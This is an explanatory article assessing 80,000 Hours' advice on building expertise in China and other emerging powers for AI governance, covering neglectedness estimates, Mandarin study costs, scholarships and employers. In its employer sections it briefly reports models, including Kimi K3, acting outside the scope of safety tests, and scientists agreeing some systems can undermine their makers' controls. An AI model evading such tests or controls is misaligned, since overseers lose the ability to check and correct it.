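# Expertise in China and other emerging powers as a skill for AI governance

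## The argument that this expertise is scarce and valuable

AI governance is the work of designing the laws, policies, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. Much of this work crosses borders, because one country's rules have little effect on developers in another. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches and advises on careers that do the most good, argues that the West has too few people who understand the other countries involved. It means China above all, but also the other "emerging powers", non-Western countries that it expects to gain world influence: India, Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It argues that building this knowledge can be one of the more useful things a person does with a career.

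### How the advice developed

80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and its early advice on China was mainly for people in that movement. In February 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, and the researcher Brian Tse published a guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, and the charity put "China specialists" on its list of priority career paths. Todd and Tse guessed that the movement needed at least ten people who had spent three or more years studying the relevant topics or living in China, with perhaps four of them working on AI. They estimated that 30 or more people would have to try the path to produce that many specialists. They thought it suited people with an interest in China and a humanities background, and steered those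 with strong quantitative skills towards AI research.

A career review limited to AI, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, followed in 2022. In October 2023 80,000 Hours published *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, which widened the subject beyond China and is now the main text. It is a skill profile, the charity's term for an article on why a skill matters, who suits it, and how to learn and use it. The charity has since revised both. The review now mentions a Chinese visa scheme launched in October 2025, and the profile gives travel advice as of January 2026.

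80,000 Hours now rates the 2018 guide "Recommended", after what it calls a medium-depth investigation. It gives the AI review the weaker rating "Sometimes recommended", after a shallow investigation. That rating means the path will be the best option for some people with especially good personal fit (how well a person is likely to do in a job compared with others who might do it). This order is odd, because 80,000 Hours treats AI as the strongest reason to learn about China. Its topic archive reverses the order, listing China-related AI work among the top-recommended careers and China–Western coordination among the sometimes-recommended ones. The labels probably deserve less weight than the charity's admission that it has investigated the AI path only shallowly.

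### The argument step by step

Across the three texts the reasoning comes to this:

1. Making advanced AI safe will take agreement between countries, possibly on a scale without precedent.
2. China is one of the countries whose agreement matters most.
3. Western institutions understand China poorly.
4. Very few people work on closing that gap where AI is concerned.

Conclusion: one more capable person working on it adds a lot.

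The case for international agreement rests on the economics of public goods. Everyone benefits when somebody reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, but whoever slows down or spends money on safety bears the whole burden, so companies and states do too little of it. Competition makes this worse, because a developer who fears coming second may neglect safety, which gives rivals a reason to do the same. 80,000 Hours cites the protection of the ozone layer as proof that countries can provide a global public good, but expects AI to be harder because the leaders stand to gain so much. It also records two doubts in its notes. Drug companies race to be first as well, yet regulation, legal liability and market pressure have kept that race from always reducing safety. And a company that arrives second can still benefit from the leader's research. If each country could manage the risk through its own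 laws, specialists in international coordination would have less to do.

China's importance is the least contested step in the argument. 80,000 Hours in 2018 placed China behind the United States and the United Kingdom in shaping advanced AI, and counted the UK only because the AI company DeepMind is headquartered in London. In its current profile, 80,000 Hours treats China as the only emerging power with its own frontier models, those near the leading edge of capability. It also cites an estimate that the Chinese government's spending on AI research is within an order of magnitude of the US government's.

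80,000 Hours lists three signs that Chinese decision-makers are interested in AI safety; if they had no interest, the problem's importance would count for little. Rules for generative AI that came into force in 2023 require security assessments. A 2025 governance framework acknowledges the possible loss of human control. At a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, leading Chinese scientists agreed that some systems can already undermine their makers' controls. The charity concludes only that the problem is "somewhat tractable", and it remains highly uncertain how far anyone can increase coordination.

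The argument is weakest in its final step, which assumes that ignorance is a large part of what prevents coordination. 80,000 Hours itself gives two reasons why US–China relations may stay strained. One is power transition theory, which holds that conflict becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state (scholars dispute both the theory and its fit to this case). The other is the difference in ideology and type of government. The charity uses both to show that coordination will not happen without effort. But both reasons concern clashes of interest and values at least as much as misunderstandings. To the extent that Washington and Beijing understand each other well and still disagree, a better-informed adviser makes less difference.

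### How many people work on it

80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people work full-time on AI governance worldwide, and that under 10% of them are actively trying to improve China–Western coordination. That gives fewer than 100 people, but a few lines later the charity writes "around 100", treating the upper limit as an estimate.

The 10% figure is based on a small sample. In October 2021 the charity counted 60 staff, including affiliates and research fellows, at two prominent organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI. Three of the 60 worked on China-related topics. That is 5%, which on a base of 1,000 would mean 50 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people, but it assumes that the two organisations were chosen at random from the field. In fact both are Western, so the count leaves out everybody at the Chinese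 universities and think tanks that the same review recommends as employers. On the other hand, "China-related topics" is a broader category than coordination, and would include an analyst who tracks Chinese chip-making for a defence think tank.

The count is also five years old, so "under 100" is safe to use only as a statement about 2021. 80,000 Hours has added events from 2025 to the review but kept the 2021 figure, while noting that the field is changing quickly and that more organisations now do relevant work in and with China. If AI governance had tripled in size since 2021, the same 5% would be 150 people. That is still very few given the stakes the charity describes, so the argument holds even if the number is fairly far off.

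The field may be small because too few people are qualified or because there are too few jobs, and a headcount can't distinguish between the two. They have very different implications for someone choosing a career. 80,000 Hours reports that organisations working on existential risks struggle to find staff who know both China and these risks, which is some evidence of a shortage of people. But in its AI review, 80,000 Hours is unsure how many full-time China specialists the research groups it lists could take on, and it expects that leading Western AI companies rarely advertise governance jobs focused on China.

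### Students of Chinese and students in China

80,000 Hours compares language enrolments to show that the West understands China poorly. In autumn 2013, American colleges had 197,757 students of French and 61,055 of Chinese, or a little over three times as many studying French. The figures come from the Modern Language Association, which runs the standard US census of language enrolments.

The MLA's latest published census covers autumn 2021, with data collection for the next due to begin in autumn 2024, according to its *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English in United States Institutions*. *Numbers of US foreign language students continue to fall*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that enrolments fell by 13.1% in Chinese and 11.1% in French between 2013 and 2016. From 2016 to 2021 they fell by over 14% in Chinese and more than 23% in French, according to the language-teaching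 lobby group JNCL-NCLIS (2023). Combining these percentages gives roughly 45,000 students of Chinese and 135,000 of French in 2021.

The old ratio of about three to one still holds, but the number of Americans learning Chinese has dropped by a quarter. Little of this drop is specific to Chinese, since enrolments across all languages fell by 16.6% between 2016 and 2021, as Inside Higher Ed reported, and Chinese enrolments fell slightly less.

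The figures for study in China are far more dramatic. Open Doors, the annual survey by the Institute of International Education, counts Americans who study abroad for academic credit. The table uses its *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026).

| Academic year | Americans studying in China | Chinese students in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 | 363,341 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 369,548 |
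| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 372,532 |
| 2020/21 | 382 | 317,299 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 290,086 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 289,526 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 277,398 |

The number of Americans studying in China peaked at nearly 15,000 in 2011/12 and began to fall well before the pandemic, according to The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026). The decline has little to do with Americans staying at home. Open Doors' *Fast Facts* (2025) lists 298,180 Americans studying abroad in 2023/24, about 0.6% of them in China. A year later the total was 313,824, with record numbers in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, as Childs reported in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026). In 2023/24 China's own number was rising fast from its low point, and it may have risen again since.

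A separate count was lower. Camp reports in *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* that before the US ambassador, Nick Burns, left Beijing in January 2025, he had embassy staff phone Chinese universities, and they counted 1,104 American students. The two counts probably differ in method as much as in timing, and both are a small fraction of the 2019 level.

*America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) offers the most direct support for the scarcity claim. It was produced by a working group of the US-China Education Trust, a nonprofit, which consulted more than 50 organisations in both countries. The report forecasts a "critical shortage" of people with first-hand knowledge of China within a decade, as today's specialists retire and nobody replaces them. It adds that most Americans who study in China are undergraduates on short programmes, and that federal agencies already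 find it hard to recruit. The trust's director, Rosie Levine, told The PIE News that the government cannot hire enough Americans with first-hand experience of China to staff the relevant offices. The trust promotes educational exchange and is asking for public money to be restored, so its claims warrant some caution, though the enrolment figures behind the forecast come from other sources.

None of these numbers measures knowledge of AI, and all of them are American, while the argument is about the West as a whole. They also leave out Chinese students in the United States, who are in the right-hand column of the table. In 2023/24 there were 159 of them for every American student in China, up from 32 in 2018/19. Many of them must know both countries better than a Westerner who has spent a year in Beijing. Knowledge of China has become scarce specifically among people whom Western governments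 will readily hire and trust, which is a narrower claim than the one 80,000 Hours makes. The narrower claim fits an observation by Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI whom 80,000 Hours cites, that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western coverage of AI, but English-speaking readers do not quickly get translations of Chinese coverage.

A shrinking supply of experts should make each newcomer more valuable, but some causes of the decline also affect newcomers. USCET describes refused visas, a more restrictive academic environment, suspended federal fellowships, and a widespread fear among students that time in China will keep them from a government career.

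### Four conditions for a large impact

Even if all the premises hold, most people who take this path should not expect to achieve much by it. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and names four things that must all be true before one person's work on China–Western coordination has a large effect:

- The person is in the right place at the right time, able to influence key decisions about AI when somebody has to make them.
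- The person has the judgement and expertise to push those decisions in a good direction.
- AI turns out to have major potential downsides or upsides.
- The coordination problem is solvable, but would not have solved itself.

The charity acknowledges that the judgement this work needs is difficult. In a note, it suggests that a clever and motivated person alive during the Industrial Revolution would have struggled to make it go better or worse in the long run. It thinks all four conditions are "somewhat unlikely" to hold together, and concludes that the median person on this path will have little impact.

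80,000 Hours attaches no probabilities to the four conditions, but the chance of meeting all of them is low under almost any values one might choose. If the conditions are independent and each has an even chance, the combined chance is one in sixteen. For a person to have an even chance of success, each condition would need a probability of about 84%. Assuming independence is also too optimistic for the field as a whole. Being in the right place and having good judgement vary from person to person, but the size of the stakes and the possibility of coordination are the same for everyone. If the US and China cannot be brought to agree, everyone in the field fails, and recruiting more people does not spread that risk.

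80,000 Hours gives two replies. The first is based on expected value, the average over all outcomes weighted by their probability. If everything goes right, the impact could be large enough to outweigh the many cases where nothing happens. This is a reasonable way to choose, and 80,000 Hours notes that careers in US AI policy face similar odds. But nobody has estimated how large the impact would be, and the calculation must also include the chance of making things worse, which 80,000 Hours takes seriously on this path in particular. The second reply is that knowledge of China remains useful if the plan for AI fails, because many other employers and global problems need it. This reply has better evidence, since the recruiting trouble that USCET found is unrelated to AI. For Americans, though, many of the obvious fallback jobs are in government, where time spent in China may itself be an obstacle.

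### Why China comes first

80,000 Hours compares countries by how much each is likely to shape new technology and how much need there is for more specialists on that country. Russia has a weaker technology industry than China, a much smaller economy and population, and slower growth. India and Brazil also seem less likely to lead in new technologies, and India has so many English speakers that plenty of people can already act as go-betweens. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have capital and energy and clearly want to become important in AI, but their eventual role is unclear and they do not compete near China's level. The charity says it has spent most of its research time on China and that the other countries are "under-explored".

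China's lead in importance is hard to dispute, but the case for ranking India lower is less developed. Both reasons for it appear in nearly the same words in the 2018 guide, and the point about English is weaker than it seems. A Western negotiator can easily talk to Indian officials and engineers in English without knowing how the Indian government makes technology policy or which experts it listens to, which are among the things 80,000 Hours wants specialists to know. If a supply of bilingual people were enough to remove the need for specialists, the quarter of a million Chinese students in the United States would weaken the case for China specialists too.

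India merits attention in 2026 partly because so many Indians study and work in the United States. It sends more students there than any other country, 339,435 in 2025/26 by the figures that Childs reports. Of these, 182,201 were on the temporary work permission open to foreign students and graduates, 27% more than a year before. With so many people entering the American workforce, India has a stake in how the US treats AI and the people who build it, whether or not it ever trains a frontier model. These numbers also mean that a Westerner with no background in India would compete with many people who have known the country all their lives, so specialising in India looks best for those who already have ties there.

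The case for expertise in the Gulf states rests on their money and electricity, since the largest AI systems need a great deal of both. If Saudi Arabia and the UAE use their capital and energy to build a large share of the world's computing power, developers could go there to escape an agreement between Washington and Beijing that ignored the Gulf. 80,000 Hours' reasoning about neglect could then favour the Gulf, because the hundredth China specialist may well add less than the fifth person who understands AI policy in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. However, 80,000 Hours gives no headcount for the Gulf and is unsure how useful Arabic would be. The case also depends on what those states become. 80,000 Hours suggests that people at the start of their careers think about which countries will matter in a few decades, and for them betting on the Gulf is more reasonable than the ranking implies.

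80,000 Hours' advice on Russia is hard to reconcile. *Specialist in emerging global powers*, a separate and shorter page on its site, still presents Russia beside India as a country to specialise in, with the rating "Sometimes recommended — under-researched". It calls for language fluency and a deep understanding of Russian institutions. But in the skill profile, 80,000 Hours advises that most Western citizens should probably not travel to Russia at all because of the war in Ukraine. A Westerner without an existing background could hardly follow both pieces of advice, so the Russian path is open mainly to people who grew up there or have already lived there for a long time.

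## Learning the language and the country

Living in a country is only part of building this skill. 80,000 Hours recommends combining a general grasp of the language and culture, which probably takes at least a year of living there, with knowledge of how the country bears on a global problem such as AI safety, and contacts among the people working on that problem. For AI, this includes knowing what influential Chinese researchers think about safety and what China's government and companies are likely to do next.

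80,000 Hours hopes that after one to two years a learner will have begun to build a strong network in the country, achieved something impressive such as near-fluency, found a fairly stable job where they keep learning about the country, and learned a good deal about a global problem. It knows only a few people who have seriously tried to gain this skill, and is not sure what success looks like. The list is demanding because near-fluency in Mandarin can take most of the two years on its own, so anyone who manages all of it in that time probably had a head start.

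80,000 Hours thinks that people early in their careers should often build another skill before focusing on a country, such as research, policy work or communication, even one unrelated to emerging powers. Knowledge of a country usually has an effect only through some other kind of work, so they will need the other skill anyway, and building it first leaves them free to change their mind. The drawback is that long language study gets harder to fit in later. A 23-year-old can move to Beijing for 18 months without setting back their career much, but a 32-year-old with a good policy job gives up much more. People who are unsure of their interest can study in the country for a month first.

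### How long Mandarin takes and what it costs

80,000 Hours estimates that a fluent English speaker needs about six months of full-time study to learn a Western European language and about 18 months to learn Chinese. The estimate relies on an old list from the US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats. That list gives about 2,200 class hours for Mandarin and 575–600 for French or Spanish. A more recent list from the institute still gives 2,200 hours for Mandarin, over 88 weeks, but 600–750 hours for the languages closest to English. By the newer list, Mandarin takes about three times as long as French and nearly four times as long as Spanish. At the US military's language school, the average Mandarin course takes 2,240 hours over 64 weeks, according to Goodfellow Air Force Base.

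The diplomats' hours are averages for reaching "Professional Working Proficiency" in both speaking and reading. Completing 2,200 hours in 18 months takes about 28 hours of class a week. The university courses that 80,000 Hours recommended in its 2018 guide provide about 15 hours a week (three a day), or fewer than 1,200 in 18 months. A learner would need to get the other 1,000 or so hours elsewhere, most obviously from a private tutor.

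At the guide's prices, tuition costs $300–500 a month and living in Beijing or Shanghai costs about $1,200 a month, so 18 months would cost $27,000–31,000. A thousand hours with a tutor at $10 an hour would bring the total to roughly $37,000–41,000. Living in a cheaper city such as Xi'an, Chongqing or Wuhan would save about $11,000. These prices are eight years old, so anyone planning a stay needs new quotes. The totals also leave out flights, insurance and lost salary, and for many Western graduates the lost salary would be the largest cost.

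For the other emerging powers, the value of learning the main language depends partly on how much decision-makers use English. The Foreign Service Institute's hours at least show how long each language would take to learn. The last column assumes the same 28 hours a week.

| Language | Emerging power | Class hours | Months of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Brazil | about 600 | 5 |
| Hindi | India | 1,100 | 9 |
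| Russian | Russia | 1,100 | 9 |
| Arabic | Saudi Arabia, UAE | 2,200 | 18 |
| Mandarin | China | 2,200 | 18 |

Arabic takes as long to learn as Mandarin, so anyone who wants to specialise in the Gulf should first find out how much they can do there in English.

### Spoken and written Chinese

The 2018 guide estimates that conversational fluency takes 6–18 months of full-time study, but that written business Chinese takes at least several years because formal Chinese differs so much from everyday speech. 80,000 Hours thinks learning to speak Chinese is probably worth the effort for a career involving China, but is much less sure about learning to write it.

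The skill profile expresses doubt that learning to write Chinese is worth it, but it also describes the fluency needed for the best paths as roughly the ability to write a newspaper article about biotechnology. These statements are not quite consistent, though each can be right for different jobs. A policy researcher at a Chinese university has to write in Chinese, but a Western adviser who interviews Chinese experts and reports back in English does not.

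Todd studied in Beijing and Dalian for three months, and he thinks most classroom teaching is inefficient. His method has three parts:

- Live in China, study full-time if possible, and try to speak Chinese all the time.
- Spend as many hours as possible in one-to-one conversation, which practises the skill the learner actually wants.
- Learn vocabulary with a spaced-repetition app, which brings each word back at growing intervals, and choose common words and words that come up in one's own conversations over those in a standard syllabus.

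He suggests starting with a university course in the mornings, leaving afternoons free for homework, tutoring and Chinese friends, and later switching entirely to tutoring. Specialist programmes such as CET, IUP, Middlebury and ACC cost more and carry less prestige than a university, but students generally learn faster in them because classes are small and everyone promises to speak only Chinese.

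Todd says he learned two to three times faster than is typical and has seen others do the same. At that rate, the diplomats' 2,200 hours would fall to 730–1,100 hours, or six to nine months. But this is one person's account of his own progress, and holding a conversation is easier than passing a test that also covers reading, so planning for 18 months is safer.

### Whether AI translation makes study unnecessary

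80,000 Hours noted in 2018 that translation apps were improving rapidly but expected Chinese to remain worth learning. An AI model can now translate a Chinese regulation into readable English in seconds, and a phone can interpret a simple conversation as it happens. Westerners therefore have much less reason to spend years learning written Chinese. This also weakens Jeffrey Ding's point that English speakers have to wait for translations of Chinese coverage, although they still need to know which documents matter.

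The case for speaking Chinese holds up better. The main reasons 80,000 Hours gives are that many people in China speak no English, and that speaking Chinese makes it easier to form friendships and shows an interest in the country. Translation software largely overcomes the language barrier, but it helps much less with friendship and trust. An official or a researcher is unlikely to talk frankly about a ministry through an app that may send the conversation to a foreign company's servers.

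The guide also describes two translation mistakes that a dictionary would not reveal. Early supporters of effective altruism translated its name literally as 有效利他主义. The word for "altruism" implied great self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game series *Resident Evil*.

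These cases are weaker evidence against AI translation than they look, because they date from 2018 or earlier. A current model would probably point out both problems if asked how the phrases sound to a Chinese reader. But someone has to think to ask, and then judge whether the answer is right. 80,000 Hours warns that the effects of a bad first message can last for years, so failing to ask can do serious harm. Choosing what to say also takes more than translation. 80,000 Hours notes that Chinese writing uses more historical references, and that an argument for caring about everyone equally might do better to quote Mozi, a philosopher of around 400 BCE, than Peter Singer.

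This supports having a fluent person check anything important, which is a much smaller demand than having everyone who works with China learn Chinese. Learning to converse in Chinese is still worth the time for people who specialise in China. Learning to write formal Chinese now looks worthwhile mainly for those who want to work inside Chinese institutions.

### Degrees and scholarships

80,000 Hours generally advises going to the highest-ranked university possible, in the West or in the country being studied, because a strong credential is probably worth more than the time abroad. There are other ways to spend time in the country. Someone interested in AI might study machine learning first and add China later, or start with economics, international relations or security studies and focus on China from the beginning.

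A few programmes combine a credential with time in China. Schwarzman Scholars is a fully funded one-year master's at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Yenching scholarship at Peking University also involves a year of study, but with more humanities courses and apparently more attention to Chinese literature. Both are extremely competitive, admit Chinese and foreign students, and introduce them to an influential network, which may be more valuable than the teaching. 80,000 Hours also recommends a dual degree from Johns Hopkins and Tsinghua. Applicants should confirm with both universities that it is still open, because political tension can end such partnerships quickly.

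80,000 Hours says about 20% of US students in China are Schwarzman Scholars. Based on the Open Doors count, that would mean 94 scholars in 2022/23 and 350 a year later, an implausible jump for a single programme. The percentage probably dates from the years when hardly any other Americans were going to study in China.

80,000 Hours suggests that Chinese citizens who want to build the same combination start by getting to know organisations that work on global risks, and ideally volunteer or intern with them. For study in the West, it mentions the Rhodes Scholarship, which has about four places a year for mainland China and one for Hong Kong, and the China Oxford Scholarship, which has up to 20 for students from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau.

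Americans who need public money have fewer options than 80,000 Hours' pages suggest, because they can't rely on the Fulbright programme to get to China. 80,000 Hours recommends Fulbright as a more prestigious way to teach English abroad, but President Trump ended its exchanges with mainland China and Hong Kong in July 2020, as Zheng reported in *US-China relations*. President Biden extended the order twice, and a bill to restore the exchanges did not become law, according to the South China Morning Post.

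In September 2025 the federal government stopped the grants that fund Foreign Language and Area Studies (FLAS) fellowships, which pay for language and regional study through American universities. The U.S. Department of Education told universities that continuing was "not in the best interest of the Federal Government". *Funding for International Education Terminated*, from the private-college association NAICU, reports that the department moved that year's $86 million to historically Black colleges. A letter to appropriators in the U.S. House of Representatives puts the loss at over 1,500 fellowships.

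Congress then approved $70.4 million for the parent programme, Title VI, in the 2026 fiscal year, although the White House had requested nothing, according to NAFSA's *Fiscal Year 2026 International Education Appropriations Request*. NAICU's *Washington Update* reports that the administration offered $70 million for new centres teaching strategically important languages instead of holding the usual competition, with applications due in July 2026. But the White House budget office has asked Congress to cancel about $70 million of Title VI money, and JNCL's *White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rescind $810 million* warns that applicants may get nothing. Some universities, including the University of Wisconsin–Madison, still had FLAS fellowships to offer for summer 2026. A student who finds one should take it, but relying on FLAS for a degree that starts in 2027 would be unwise.

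The Boren Awards, which fund language study for people who intend to work for the federal government, have survived better. The 2025 annual report from NSEP, the national security education programme behind the awards, lists new scholars for that year. 80,000 Hours reports that Boren names China among its preferred destinations. Applicants should ask whether the awards currently fund study on the mainland. Time there may also complicate the government career the awards are meant to lead to.

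### Working in the country

Teaching English is the easiest way to start. 80,000 Hours gives typical pay of $15,000–30,000 a year with accommodation, sometimes for only four hours' work a day. It says that most native speakers with a degree can get a job in China, though India is harder without experience. One employer, First Leap, is listed as paying $2,100–2,800 a month, which is more than the $1,500–1,700 a month that a language student needs in Beijing at 2018 prices. Teaching could therefore cover the full cost of learning Chinese, though learning would take longer. But China has been clamping down on private tutoring, so First Leap's terms may be out of date. Teaching also brings fewer useful skills and contacts than the other routes.

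A job at a strong company in China teaches more. 80,000 Hours suggests start-ups funded by leading Chinese investors, such as HongShan, IDG Capital and Hillhouse, and notes that many roles in product management, operations or marketing need no technical background. One investor offered to recommend companies to people who ask. The local office of a Western consultancy or finance firm may be a better-known employer, but China has been cracking down on foreign consultancies, and salaries are generally lower outside Hong Kong. China's new K visa is meant to allow engineers and scientists longer and more flexible stays. 80,000 Hours advises people in these jobs to learn and make contacts before they try to change anything.

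Journalism requires good Chinese from the start, but it gives reporters a reason to question almost anyone. The big news agencies often hire young reporters for their bureaus abroad, and a new graduate can expect to do about six months of internships before getting a full-time job. Westerners often find it easier to join an English-language publication based in China, such as the *South China Morning Post*, Caixin or Sixth Tone. 80,000 Hours advises against working for Chinese state media, where most of the work is likely to be polishing translations.

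It also suggests working in philanthropy, either at research centres such as the China Global Philanthropy Institute in Shenzhen or at Western foundations with Chinese programmes. People who do this work learn how people in China think about doing good, and they may meet wealthy donors. For AI governance, it is probably the least direct of these routes. Someone who works at a technology company, or reports on one, learns about the country and the problem at the same time.

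### Whether there is enough time

Somebody who starts learning Mandarin from scratch in January 2027 and studies full-time will finish in mid-2028. A one-year master's takes them to mid-2029, and two years in a first job to mid-2031. If governments and companies make the main decisions about advanced AI before then, most of this preparation will come too late.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to helping the world through the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd set out three scenarios. In the first, AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls for decades. A student starting Mandarin now would be too late for most of the first scenario, barely in time for the second,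 and well prepared for the third.

Todd does not think everyone should plan for the shortest scenario. Work on AI has more leverage the earlier it happens, because fewer people are doing it then, but a person's ability to help grows with experience. He suggests that someone with ten years in government may be able to do 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. The best year to aim for is when these two trends balance, which for most young people is somewhat later than the earliest plausible date for AGI. People with established careers have less to gain from further preparation, so they can concentrate on the short scenarios.

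Todd was talking about careers in general, and whether his reasoning favors learning Mandarin depends on what a person already knows. Mandarin is a reasonable bet on the slower scenarios for a 20-year-old student who enjoys languages, but probably a poor one for a 35-year-old AI policy specialist who speaks no Chinese, because the 18 months would come out of the years when they could do the most. Someone who already speaks Chinese is in the best position, since Todd says people can move into AI policy and similar work within a couple of months, even without a background in AI, and nobody can learn Mandarin that fast. If time is short, the quickest way to get more people who understand both China and AI is to teach AI governance to people who already know China.

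## Where the expertise is used

Knowing a country well is rarely a job in itself. 80,000 Hours gives three steps for putting the knowledge to use, which people can take in any order:

1. Choose one to three global problems to focus on.
2. Build a complementary skill, such as research, communication, policy work or building organisations.
3. Find a job that applies this skill to the problem and also draws on knowledge of the country.

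The third step is the hardest because few such jobs exist. The charity advises people who can't find one to take a job that builds their skills, even if it has nothing to do with the country, and switch back later. This is sensible for a year or two. But contacts move on and policies change, so a China specialist who spends five years on British AI policy will have to rebuild some contacts and learn what has changed.

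The charity names local AI employers only for China, so people who specialise in India or the Gulf will have to find the equivalents themselves.

| Employer | Whom the work can influence | How much citizenship matters |
|---|---|---|
| Western think tanks | Western officials, the press, Chinese counterparts | Little, except in the few posts that need a security clearance |
| Chinese think tanks and policy institutes | Chinese ministries | A great deal |
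| Chinese AI companies and university labs | Developers and, later, Chinese industry standards | Less, though Chinese language skills matter |
| Western AI companies | The company itself and the Chinese researchers who follow it | Little for most posts |
| Long-term research groups and translation projects | Researchers and readers in both countries | Hardly at all |

### Western think tanks and research groups

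A China analyst at a think tank follows Chinese AI, writes reports and briefs officials. Journalists often quote these analysts, and some analysts take part in track-two dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from different countries. 80,000 Hours recommends the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Brookings Institution, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Experts at GovAI, CNAS and CSET have testified before the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China.

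Carnegie and Brookings both worked on US–China AI relations in 2026. Reuters quoted Scott Singer, co-director of Carnegie's China AI Initiative, on the official talks (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Brookings published proposals for the talks in July and held a discussion of them in October, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

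Applicants have options beyond the five names on the charity's list. At least four other think tanks have people working on the subject: the Asia Society, the German Marshall Fund, the Institute for Security and Technology, and New America.

Not all of this work improves coordination. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended US-China AI talks as a way to see where China is going with AI. Chu also said that they help the US understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). An analyst who supplies this knowledge is useful to Washington, but could as easily intensify the rivalry as calm it.

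80,000 Hours says that national security think tanks may face pressure to help policymakers gain or keep an advantage, and warns that a job at a think tank with an anti-China reputation can make later coordination work much harder. An employer's reputation in Beijing therefore deserves some weight, even for someone who never plans to work in China.

Research groups that take a longer view, such as GovAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, give researchers more room to look for solutions that serve both countries. A researcher there might study the political forces that will shape how China uses advanced AI, or recommend ways to reduce racing between companies. The charity suggests volunteering or contract work for people who can't get a full-time post there. This suits people who can propose a project and run it with little direction, which most beginners can't do.

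### Chinese think tanks and universities

Most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some affiliation with the government, so their researchers can reach policymakers more directly than researchers at most Western think tanks can. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology answers to the industry ministry. The dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance chairs an expert committee that the science ministry set up. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and most of its members are retired officials.

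Because these roles are so close to government, 80,000 Hours thinks foreigners are unlikely to get them. It knows of no public rule that bars foreigners from handling sensitive government information, but China's State Secrets Law exposes them to serious legal risk. Among Chinese citizens, the best posts usually go to graduates of universities such as Peking, Tsinghua and Renmin. Employers tend to prefer a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to one in the humanities, and a postgraduate degree in public policy also helps.

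These institutes still work on the subject. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, CISS deputy director Xiao (2026) argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. Another CISS report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, compares the two countries' approaches. Fudan University's AI governance centre analysed the May summit. Foreigners who can't join such institutes can meet their staff in unofficial dialogues, which are probably the most realistic way for a Western specialist to reach Chinese policymakers.

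Concordia AI, which the charity leaves out, is a partial exception to the pattern. It is a Beijing social enterprise devoted to AI safety and governance, founded by Brian Tse, who co-wrote the charity's 2018 guide. It publishes reports and a newsletter in English about AI safety in China and works with people in both countries. It is a more natural employer than a ministry's think tank for a bilingual person who wants to do coordination work from inside China.

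### AI companies and laboratories

Safety researchers at Chinese companies can work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), robustness, or understanding how models work inside. 80,000 Hours lists nine possible employers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and the Qwen team at Alibaba, and notes that most have done some work relevant to safety. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among several models that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests in 2026, a kind of behavior that such researchers could help prevent.

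The charity recommends these jobs only under leaders who already care about the risks, because a junior employee can rarely change a company's attitude. The main hope is that a researcher will eventually become senior and may then help to write industry standards. Foreigners have a better chance of getting these jobs than jobs at think tanks, since Chinese companies and laboratories have recently tried to recruit more of them. But some of these companies are on the US Entity List, and any of these jobs may do more to speed up AI than to make it safer.

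Governance jobs at Chinese companies are harder to recognise from their titles. Tencent and Alibaba have research institutes that speak for them on policy, and DeepSeek has advertised compliance work under the title "AGI Legal Counsel", a job that requires legal training. At other companies, someone working in government relations or strategy might have to raise AI governance themselves. Some of these roles probably do more for the company's image than for safety, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

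University laboratories offer more freedom. Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab works on safety, and its researchers have collaborated with Alibaba. The Beijing Academy of AI does technical work and holds conferences that promote international cooperation. Professors also teach, so a single professor can interest many younger researchers in safety.

Western companies rarely advertise governance jobs focused on China, but an employee who knows the country may be able to create one by starting research with Chinese academics or predicting how Beijing will react to an announcement. Such advice would have been useful in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).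 A blog affiliated with Chinese state media later attacked the company. An adviser could have predicted the anger but probably couldn't have changed the decision, because sharing Mythos with China was politically impossible in Washington.

Citizenship may come to matter more at these companies, because a foreign employee who is barred from using a company's best model will struggle to advise on that model's risks. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two strongest models, and by mid-July it had lifted the restriction on only one.

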